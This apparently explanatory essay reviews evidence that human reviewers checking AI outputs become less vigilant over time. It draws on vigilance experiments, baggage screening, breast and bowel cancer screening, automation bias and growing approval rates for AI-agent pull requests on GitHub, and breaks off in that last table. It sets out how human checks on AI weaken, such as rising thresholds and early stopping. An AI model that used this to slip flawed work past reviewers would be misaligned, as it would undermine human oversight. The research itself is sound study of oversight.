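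Attacks were also fairly common in the cybersecurity task. In a 2019 experiment by Claypoole, Dever and colleagues, which also used digits, at most 2% of events were signals, and detections fell by roughly 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the rarity of signals may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the cybersecurity task is not enough to conclude that people who read symbols perform steadily over time.

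The lapse rate seems more likely to carry over to other work. Gyles and colleagues estimated it at about 6% over the whole watch. In an earlier study by other researchers, participants who were interrupted and asked what they were thinking about reported being off task 6.09% of the time. Both figures may describe the same state of mind, but neither shows whether people were distracted, dozing or deliberately thinking about something else.

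### How far watch-keeping resembles review

A typical recent experiment lasts about 12 minutes, and Mackworth's longest watches lasted two hours. A half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, so a vigilance decrement alone should not make a reviewer worse over several months. A lasting change needs another cause, such as experience of how often the AI is wrong. The threshold may still shift over months by a process similar to the one that shifts it within a session. Someone who needs ten minutes to learn that skipped steps are rare in a watch-keeping task may need several months to learn that serious bugs are rare.

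Minutes may also be the wrong unit for comparing these tasks with AI review. At 40 events a minute, participants in a 12-minute watch make 480 judgements. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each output would need 24 hours of work to make as many. If the threshold shifts with the number of items seen, the laboratory decrement corresponds to several days of review, but if it shifts with time spent without a break, it corresponds to part of a morning. None of these experiments separates these two possibilities for slow, self-paced work. Reviewers can also slow down when an item looks difficult or skim when it looks easy, whereas in the laboratory the next item appears whether or not the participant is ready.

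Laboratory signals are simple and clearly defined. Experiments with more complicated displays have had contradictory results, which *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes as perplexing. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Reviewing a long code change for bugs, security holes and poor design is more complicated than any of these tasks, and it isn't clear which result applies.

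Most participants in the recent experiments were students or online volunteers who had practiced for only a few minutes and faced no consequences for a miss. Fisk and Schneider instead gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could detect certain targets automatically, and found no decrement for those targets. The decrement remained in tasks that still required deliberate effort. Similarly, an experienced programmer may spot a familiar mistake automatically but has to reason through an unfamiliar one. The wartime radar observers, who had long training and knew what a missed submarine could do, still missed more submarines as the watch went on.

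## Airport baggage screeners and rare targets

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which bags a colleague should search by hand. Sending a bag for a search corresponds to rejecting an AI output, and sending a harmless bag is a false rejection. Screening is more like reviewing AI outputs than watch-keeping is, because the image stays in view until the screener moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes the same difference between radiology and watch-keeping. Bags containing real bombs or guns are extremely rare.

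In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used an artificial baggage-screening task to test whether rarity alone makes people miss targets. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

Follow-up experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 pointed to a higher threshold as the cause of the misses. People who searched for rare targets missed more of them but also made fewer false alarms, and d' did not fall. The researchers tried seven ways to reduce the misses. Pairing up searchers, forcing people to answer more slowly, and mixing common targets with the rare ones did not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts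 of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

### How far the threshold moves

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions with targets in 1–30% of trials and conditions with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, the threshold (c) was higher by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity (d') was lower by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

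The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also found about 140 comparisons that met their criteria, but fewer than half had enough data to analyse.

One explanation for the shift is that people try to keep their misses and false alarms equal in number. Schwark and colleagues (2012) favour this account in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*. For a searcher with a sensitivity (d') of 2.12 who views 1,000 images, the two kinds of error balance at a catch rate of 86% if half the images contain a target. If only 20 do, they balance at 44%, with about 11 misses and 11 false alarms. Searchers whose misses equal their false alarms report exactly as many targets as there are, which is the rule Craig found in watch-keeping studies.

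To follow such a rule, people need to know how rare targets are, which they can learn from feedback. In the pooled studies, feedback after every trial enlarged the threshold shift by almost one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. Both groups raised their thresholds when abnormal cells were rare and they received feedback, but neither group's threshold changed significantly without it. In some judgement tasks without feedback, people even broaden what they count as a target as targets become rare, which matters most for content moderation.

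Most reviewers at work rarely find out quickly whether they were right. A programmer who approves a code change may not learn for months whether it contained a bug. The laboratory experiments that gave feedback may therefore overstate how far, or at least how fast, such a reviewer's threshold shifts.

People respond to the rarity of particular targets as well as to the overall rate of targets. Players of the mobile game Airport Scanner had to look for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If an AI system often makes small mistakes, its reviewers could therefore stay alert to those mistakes but miss an unusual one. The game's catch rates do not show whether players needed more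 evidence before reporting the rarest items or had too little practice at recognising them.

### Whether d' suits X-ray images

X-ray screening appears to break the assumption of equally wide curves on which d' rests. Several studies suggest that the curve for dangerous bags is about 1.7 times as wide as the one for harmless bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, therefore recommends a measure called d_a, which allows for unequal widths:

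d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the dangerous one, or about 0.6.

Sterchi and colleagues (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, compared detection measures by changing screeners' instructions. Screeners judged two blocks of images as they would at a checkpoint. In two other blocks, they passed a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Changing the instructions should mainly move the threshold, so a good measure of sensitivity should stay about the same. Buser cites this study among several that cast doubt on the sensitivity measure d' for baggage screening.

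Sensitivity can fall even when d' stays the same. When a screener's catch rate falls from 80% to 60% and their false rejection rate from 10% to 3%, d' stays at 2.12, but with s at 0.6, d_a falls from 1.95 to 1.67. If the curves differ this much in width, a flat d' implies some loss of sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues also pooled studies of searches for letters and shapes, for which 0.6 may be wrong. Their result is strong evidence that thresholds rise, but it doesn't rule out a small loss of sensitivity.

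### Stopping the search early

A screener can miss a gun after looking straight at it, or by never looking at it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, built a model that includes both kinds of miss. In one of their experiments, the share of images with a target rose and fell over 1,000 trials. People's thresholds and the time they took to answer that there was no target tracked this share, but their sensitivity and the time they took to report a target did not.

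Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that searchers use two criteria. One is how much evidence they need before calling an object a target. The other, the quitting threshold, determines how long they keep looking before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence about each object and give up sooner. Eye-tracking supports the claim that they give up sooner. According to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer.

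Early stopping can look like lost sensitivity. Suppose, for example, that every bag contains ten objects, and that a dangerous bag contains one threat. A screener recognises 90% of the threats they look at and mistakes 1% of the harmless objects they look at for threats. They reject the bag if any object they look at seems to be a threat.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at all ten objects | 91% | 9.6% | 2.64 | −0.01 |
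| Stops after seven objects | 65% | 6.8% | 1.89 | 0.55 |
| Looks at all ten, needs more evidence | 65% | 0.6% | 2.88 | 1.05 |
| Stops after nine, needs somewhat more evidence | 65% | 1.1% | 2.68 | 0.95 |

Stopping after seven of the ten objects in a bag lowers d' from 2.64 to 1.89, although the screener judges each object as well as before. Most of the additional misses are threats among the three objects the screener never looked at. Demanding more evidence about each object slightly raises d' for the whole bag. A screener who stops somewhat earlier and demands somewhat more evidence can end up with nearly the same d' as before, so a steady d' does not prove that people are still searching as thoroughly.

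Early stopping resembles a lapse, except that the screener examines part of every bag instead of skipping some bags entirely. Similarly, a code reviewer might read only seven of the ten files in every change. Retraining this reviewer to recognise bugs would do little to catch those in the three unread files. Records of how long people spend on the items they approve, or which parts they open, could reveal this problem, but counts of catches and false rejections cannot.

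Some misses in the laboratory happen because people get into the habit of pressing the "no target" key after hundreds of harmless images and may press it before they have taken in the image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this habit as an explanation for the effect of rare targets in some circumstances. The habit does not explain the whole effect, since forcing people to slow down did not help in the 2007 experiments. Other researchers have reported that a forced delay can reduce the threshold shift, so the habit probably matters more in some tasks than in others.

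### Threat image projection

Real threats are too rare to show how well a screener performs. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require it, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The system typically adds a fictional threat to 1–4% of images. Screeners don't know which images these are, but they learn right after each decision whether they caught or missed a projected threat.

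The airport can then calculate each screener's catch rate, but collecting enough data takes time. Buser estimates that a screener must see about 100 projected threats before the rate is reasonably reliable. Even with 100, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way if the true catch rate is 86%. Screeners in one field study saw fewer than three projected threats in a typical 20-minute session, so they would need about 36 sessions to reach 100.

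About a third of the projected threat images also look unrealistic, according to Buser's account of work by Riz à Porta and colleagues, so screeners may sometimes recognise the projection instead of the weapon. Buser compared the projection data with covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, and concluded that threat projection can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect threats.

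Airports know which projected threats a screener caught, but they often do not record which of the other rejected bags were harmless, so they cannot calculate the screener's sensitivity (d') or decision threshold (c).

### Performance during a session

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening at checkpoints to 20 minutes, after which screeners must take a break or do another job. Buser suspects that the limit comes from vigilance research rather than studies of baggage screening. Several researchers have since tested what happens when screeners screen for longer than that.

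In laboratory studies, researchers know which bags are harmless, so they can count false alarms. Ghylin and colleagues (2007) tested professional screeners over four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, the screeners caught fewer targets, raised fewer false alarms and spent less time on each image, which suggests a higher threshold. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), one group of professionals screened for an hour without a break while another rested for ten minutes after every 20. Sensitivity did not decline over the hour in either group. But at a target rate of 12.5%, false alarms fell after the first 20 minutes, and the screeners answered increasingly quickly. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

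Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used threat projection data from an airport to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. Screeners' catch rate remained stable when they had few images to inspect, but when they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The airport's data did not include false alarms, so it is unclear whether the screeners lost sensitivity or shifted their threshold.

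*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial at another airport. In it, 22 screeners were asked to work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. They inspected over 430,000 images in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. In the longer sessions, the catch rate fell only when the workload was high, as it was for about 15% of images. At every workload, screeners became slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a search as the session went on.

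Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms either, but they knew the share of all bags that screeners rejected. That share fell, whereas a loss of sensitivity with the same c should have raised it, so the fall suggests a higher threshold or earlier stopping. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the rejected bags included an unknown number with water bottles and other prohibited items, and screeners may have been missing more of these. Buser's thesis concludes from the laboratory and field studies together that screeners' response tendency shifts and their sensitivity does not decline. The laboratory results support this well, but Buser and colleagues say in the field paper that their data could not settle the matter.

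Screeners in the trial could also stop when they felt tired, so the data from the later minutes of long sessions came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. This may have hidden some of the decline.

The trial also measured change over several months, which is rare. The catch rate rose in the group with longer sessions and stayed about the same in the other. Both groups sent more bags for a search and took longer over each image as time went on, which Buser and colleagues attribute to seasonal changes in passengers and their baggage. So these screeners did not become more likely to approve bags, at least while they were getting regular feedback on projected threats.

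A much larger data set shows a small decline in the catch rate within sessions. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 decisions on projected threats by 1,482 screeners at one European airport. Their model implies that the catch rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time into the session, and that it fell faster at high workloads. Most sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the data provide little evidence about longer ones.

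The decision times in that study are more informative than the catch rate. As a session went on, screeners spent less and less time on the threats they missed, but about as long as before on those they caught. Latscha and colleagues argue that a simple threshold shift does not explain this pattern, and neither does depleted attention, which should make people slower. They prefer Rubinstein's 2020 proposal that people save effort by unconsciously shortening their searches, which in Wolfe and Van Wert's terms is a drop in the quitting threshold.

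The same screeners sometimes worked at the busy checkpoint and sometimes in a quiet room. In the quiet room they caught 1.14 percentage points more of the projected threats, found them faster and spent longer on images where they missed a threat. Latscha and colleagues suggest that without a queue of passengers, screeners worried less about delaying people with unnecessary searches and so rejected bags more readily. Still, the differences between individual screeners were much larger than the effects of location, workload or time.

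### Bursts of frequent targets

The one remedy that worked in 2007 was to break up long periods of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts of frequent targets and full feedback. Searchers kept the lower threshold from these bursts when targets became rare again. Caruso and colleagues explain that searchers based their estimate of the target rate on the bursts because they got feedback only then.

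In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tested this on newly trained airport screeners, who inspected five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. The screeners caught more threats in the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Their threshold was lower in the fifth set than in the first three, so training had not made them immune to the effect of rare targets, but the fourth set had counteracted it.

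The benefit lasted for at least one set of bags, and then the test ended. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a burst before a search as a "booster shot" that works "at least for a while". Neither the 2007 nor the 2013 result shows whether a burst in the morning would still help that afternoon.

Because bursts lower the threshold, they also cause more false rejections. Suppose a burst raises a screener's catch rate from 60% back to 80% and the false rejection rate from 3% back to 10%. If one bag in 1,000 contains a threat, the airport catches one more threat in every 5,000 bags and searches about 350 more harmless ones. The extra searches may be justified when the target is a bomb, but not when it is a minor formatting error in a document.

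False feedback can lower the threshold in a similar way. Schwark and colleagues told participants that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses, and the participants then found more of the rare targets. Kunar and colleagues later exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammography task, which pushed participants' thresholds too low. An employer that used false feedback would have to deceive its staff about their work.

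### How planted threats affect the threshold

Airports project fake threats into X-ray images of bags both to measure screeners' performance and to keep them alert, but these aims conflict. Nearly all the bombs screeners see are projected, so the catch rate describes how they perform when threats appear in 1–4% of bags. If they could tell that no threats would be projected for a while, they might set a much higher threshold for flagging a bag.

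Changing the share of images with projected threats can also change the catch rate, even if screeners tell dangerous bags from harmless ones exactly as well as before. Suppose a screener with a d' of 2.12 catches 60% of threats when the airport projects them onto 2% of images. If the airport doubles that share to 4% and the screener adjusts as much as an ideal observer would, the catch rate rises to 72% and the false rejection rate rises from 3% to 6%. Real people usually adjust less than this, but an airport that looked only at catches could mistake even a partial adjustment for better detection. A team reviewing AI outputs could make the same mistake if it changes how many planted items it uses.

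If the rate of projected threats stays constant and the threats are equally difficult, results can be compared from month to month. A low rate limits the effect on the threshold but makes measurement slower. At five bags a minute, a screener who sees threats in 4% of images will see 100 of them in 2,500 bags, which takes a little over eight hours. At 1%, seeing 100 threats takes 10,000 bags and more than 33 hours, by which time the threshold may have moved again.

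## Cancer screening over long sessions and after months with AI

Cancer screening programmes keep much better records of their false alarms than airports do. In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall her for further tests, which show whether she has cancer. A recall corresponds to rejecting an AI output. Misses come to light more slowly, when a woman who got the all-clear develops symptoms before her next screening.

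The UK screens women for breast cancer every three years. Readers there find 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 2.9 per 1,000 appear between screenings, according to *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016). Readers also recall 3.3% of women who turn out not to have cancer. If readers had missed every cancer that appeared between screenings, they would be catching 75% of cancers. The true figure is probably higher, because some of those tumours grew after the screening.

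### A trial of reading order

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 40 women. If readers got worse at spotting cancer during a batch, two readers working in the same order would be at their worst for the same women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested a simple remedy by giving the second reader the batch in reverse order, so that no woman came last for both.

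The trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. For each batch, a computer randomly assigned the two readers to the same order or to opposite orders. Using opposite orders made no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and recalled 4.14% and 4.17% respectively. The two readers disagreed about equally often in both groups.

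Individual readers did change during a batch, but the remedy had assumed a different change. The first reader chose to recall 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the 40th woman, while the odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at both points (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). However, a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and these first results did not include cancers that appeared after the screening.

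### Up to 200 women without a break

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial's data with three years of follow-up. The data covered 1,069,566 women, of whom 8,761 had a cancer detected at screening and 2,046 had one that appeared later. Readers often worked through several batches in a row, so they counted how many women's mammograms a reader had examined since last pausing for at least 20 minutes.

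The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% by the 40th woman, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Sensitivity (d') showed no corresponding change, but the threshold (c) rose. The order of the cases does not explain the fall in recall rate, because it occurred whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards. The rate also fell in sessions of every length, which rules out the explanation that long sessions attracted quick readers who recalled few women.

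Lapses don't fit these results well, because they would have cut recalls and cancer detection equally. The recall rate fell by 30% over the course of 200 women, and the data rule out a fall that large in cancer detection.

These results do not rule out a smaller decline in detection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe detection as unchanged, but they estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, the odds fall by about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

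A threshold shift alone would cause a loss within this range. In the first session of the day, readers correctly cleared 95.3% of healthy women among the first 30 cases and 96.5% among cases 91 to 200. If a reader starts with a catch rate of 80% and d' stays the same, that shift lowers the catch rate to 76%. If about 10 in 1,000 women have cancer, the reader would miss one more cancer for every 30 or so additional healthy women spared a recall.

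A larger study from Norway did find such a loss. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The first two columns below come from their estimates, and d' and c are calculated with the formulas.

| Position in session | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
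| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.81 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

This is close to a pure threshold shift. The catch rates are too high because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist found it, which leaves out cancers that both overlooked. Also, d' holds steady only if we assume the curves are equally wide. With the unequal widths that researchers have estimated for baggage X-rays, the measure d_a would fall from 2.64 to 2.48.

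Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers recall women on such slight signs that they would miss few additional cancers by raising their threshold, whereas Norwegian readers would miss more. That may be so, but the Norwegian readers flagged at least as many healthy women. The two studies may not disagree, because the number of cancers found per 1,000 readings in Norway fell by 10% between the 10th and the 200th woman, from 4.0 to 3.6, which is well within the range for England.

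In the Norwegian records, radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a session but only 3.8 after the 66th. Much of this gap probably arose because radiologists first read suspicious cases that colleagues had pointed out. Backmann and colleagues therefore excluded the first three positions from their models. Reviewers who check the most worrying AI outputs first would similarly catch fewer problems later in a session, even if their sensitivity and threshold stayed the same.

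It is less clear why the threshold rises. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they are unlikely to be learning anew in each session that cancer is rare. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a run of healthy images lowers a reader's expectation of finding cancer in the next one. In Norway, faster reading explained only about 17% of the fall in cancers found.

Rest reverses at least part of the shift. English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after eight or more hours away, and shorter breaks restored that rate less fully. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers review up to 200 women without interruption if they wish, because fewer women then face unnecessary tests. This contrasts with the airport rule that screeners must stop after 20 minutes, and it makes sense only if the readers' threshold for recalling women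 was too low at the start.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of a change over months comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the exam. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use such a system perform when it is off.

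Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the day. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

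Other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took or why 37% of the patients had come. The centre with the highest initial detection rate had the largest fall, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

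The colonoscopies with AI also suggest that something besides unaided skill changed. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The difference may be chance, but if only unaided skill had declined, one would expect the rate with AI to match or exceed the earlier rate.

Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change in a few months, so time alone should not have affected the results. If so, AI is also less likely to have eroded those skills in three months, especially since the doctors still worked without it on many days.

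### Why the detection rate cannot identify the cause

If relying on the AI's marks gives doctors less practice at telling faint or flat adenomas from harmless tissue, the resulting loss of skill would lower their sensitivity. Budzyń and colleagues, however, suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. Such doctors may search less carefully even if they can recognise adenomas as well as before.

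The detection rate can't separate these possibilities because it is roughly the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the catch rate, and it doesn't include false alarms. In colonoscopy, a false alarm would be removing tissue that the laboratory finds harmless. Suppose that 40% of patients have one adenoma each and that doctors at first make a false alarm in 10% of the others. At least four changes could then produce the fall that Budzyń and colleagues observed.

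| | Patients with an adenoma | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 71% | 10% | 28.4% |
| Fewer patients have adenomas | 31.5% | 71% | 10% | 22.4% |
| Higher threshold | 40% | 56% | 5% | 22.4% |
| Lower sensitivity, same c | 40% | 56% | 19% | 22.4% |
| A fifth of the bowel not inspected | 40% | 56% | 8% | 22.4% |

A rise in removals of harmless polyps would have supported lost skill, and a sharp fall would have suggested a higher threshold. Some colonoscopy trials report these removals, so researchers could look for either pattern.

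The kinds of growth that doctors missed offer a weaker clue. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Doctors who left parts of the bowel uninspected would probably have missed advanced adenomas as well as small ones, whereas a higher threshold or weaker recognition would mostly make them miss subtle ones. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of almost half.

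In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, in which a clinician accepts a wrong AI suggestion on the spot, from a slower process they call skill reallocation. In skill reallocation, clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and they turn their attention to other tasks. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

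### Later studies of skill loss

The closest later test found no lasting loss in detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

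| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. Among the experienced doctors, rates fell for three and rose for three. The confidence interval for this group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

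Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI by the last period, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. They suggest that any harm may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, "deskilling" is misleading, since an effect that fades so readily looks more like a change in attention or effort than a lost skill.

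Detection without AI did not decline either among Japanese doctors who kept switching between rooms with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls these results reassuring but notes that the study covered only one centre and that its team included developers of the AI.

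The overall detection rate may also hide changes in the kinds of growths doctors find. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it (31 against 16). They suspect that the AI drew attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that these numbers are small, that the patients probably differed in ways the matching did not account for, and that cancers this large, averaging about 2 centimetres, would be hard to overlook with or without AI.

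Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because their comparison groups consist of doctors whom AI has already made worse. A study of 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration avoids this problem by comparing hospitals with their own past. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at those that did not. The benefit there was therefore real, but the study does not show how the doctors would perform if the AI were switched off.

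Doctors who train with AI may never acquire the skill. But in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies, though the study had only six participants, too few to settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in the Polish study.

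### The immediate pull of a suggestion

A wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist on the first day with an AI system, before any skill has had time to fade. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

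In signal detection terms, an AI suggestion can shift a reader's threshold from one case to the next. Suppose a reader working alone catches 80% of cancers with 10% false alarms. With AI, the reader lowers the threshold by 0.6 standard deviations when the AI flags a mammogram and raises it by 0.6 when it does not. If the AI correctly classifies 90% of cancers and 90% of healthy women, and its errors are unrelated to the reader's, the reader now catches 89% of cancers with 5% false alarms. But among the cancers the AI misses, the reader catches 60% instead of 80%.

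The reader in this example has become more accurate overall but worse at correcting the AI. The overall figures may matter most for a radiologist, but someone whose job is to catch an AI's errors needs to know about the 60%, which an overall d' doesn't show. Dratsch and colleagues report results separately for correct and incorrect suggestions, so their results show the AI's pull on readers but not whether a real AI, with fewer errors, would help or harm readers on balance.

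*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested how false alarms affect readers. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans "unremarkable", compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time in both conditions. The false marks made inexperienced readers more likely to suspect disease, which is a shift towards rejection. Whether AI makes people approve more or less therefore depends on which kind of error it makes.

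Some scores don't show which way reviewers' thresholds move. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This score treats missed cancers and false alarms alike, so it measures only how strongly people follow the AI.

Colonoscopy studies are more informative when they report both adenomas found and harmless growths removed. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that AI helps doctors find more adenomas but also leads them to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. The increase in both suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from a lower threshold. A trial with 1,373 patients, reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* (2025), found no clear change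 in adenoma detection or harmless removals. Doctors found adenomas in 54.7% of patients with AI and 53.9% without it, and the rates for removing harmless growths were 14.7% and 13.4%.

These comparisons measure how having AI present affects a decision, not how reviewers change as they get used to it. The order of testing can make these two effects hard to separate. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read mammograms first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Any change in the radiologists over those weeks would look like an effect of the AI. To find out whether AI's influence on readers grows with experience, researchers would need to give the same readers wrong suggestions in their first week with an AI and again months later.

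## Review of code written by AI agents

Researchers know a lot about what code reviewers decide but much less about whether those decisions were right. A bug can go unnoticed for years, and hardly anyone tests a change after a reviewer rejects it. Software teams therefore rarely get as clear an answer as cancer screening programmes, which eventually learn which women had cancer.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code. Developers there call a proposed change a pull request. A reviewer can approve it, request changes or leave comments without giving a verdict, and someone then merges it into the program or closes it. AI coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex now open pull requests too.

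### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. They put each person's reviews in chronological order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest tenth.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% |
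| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

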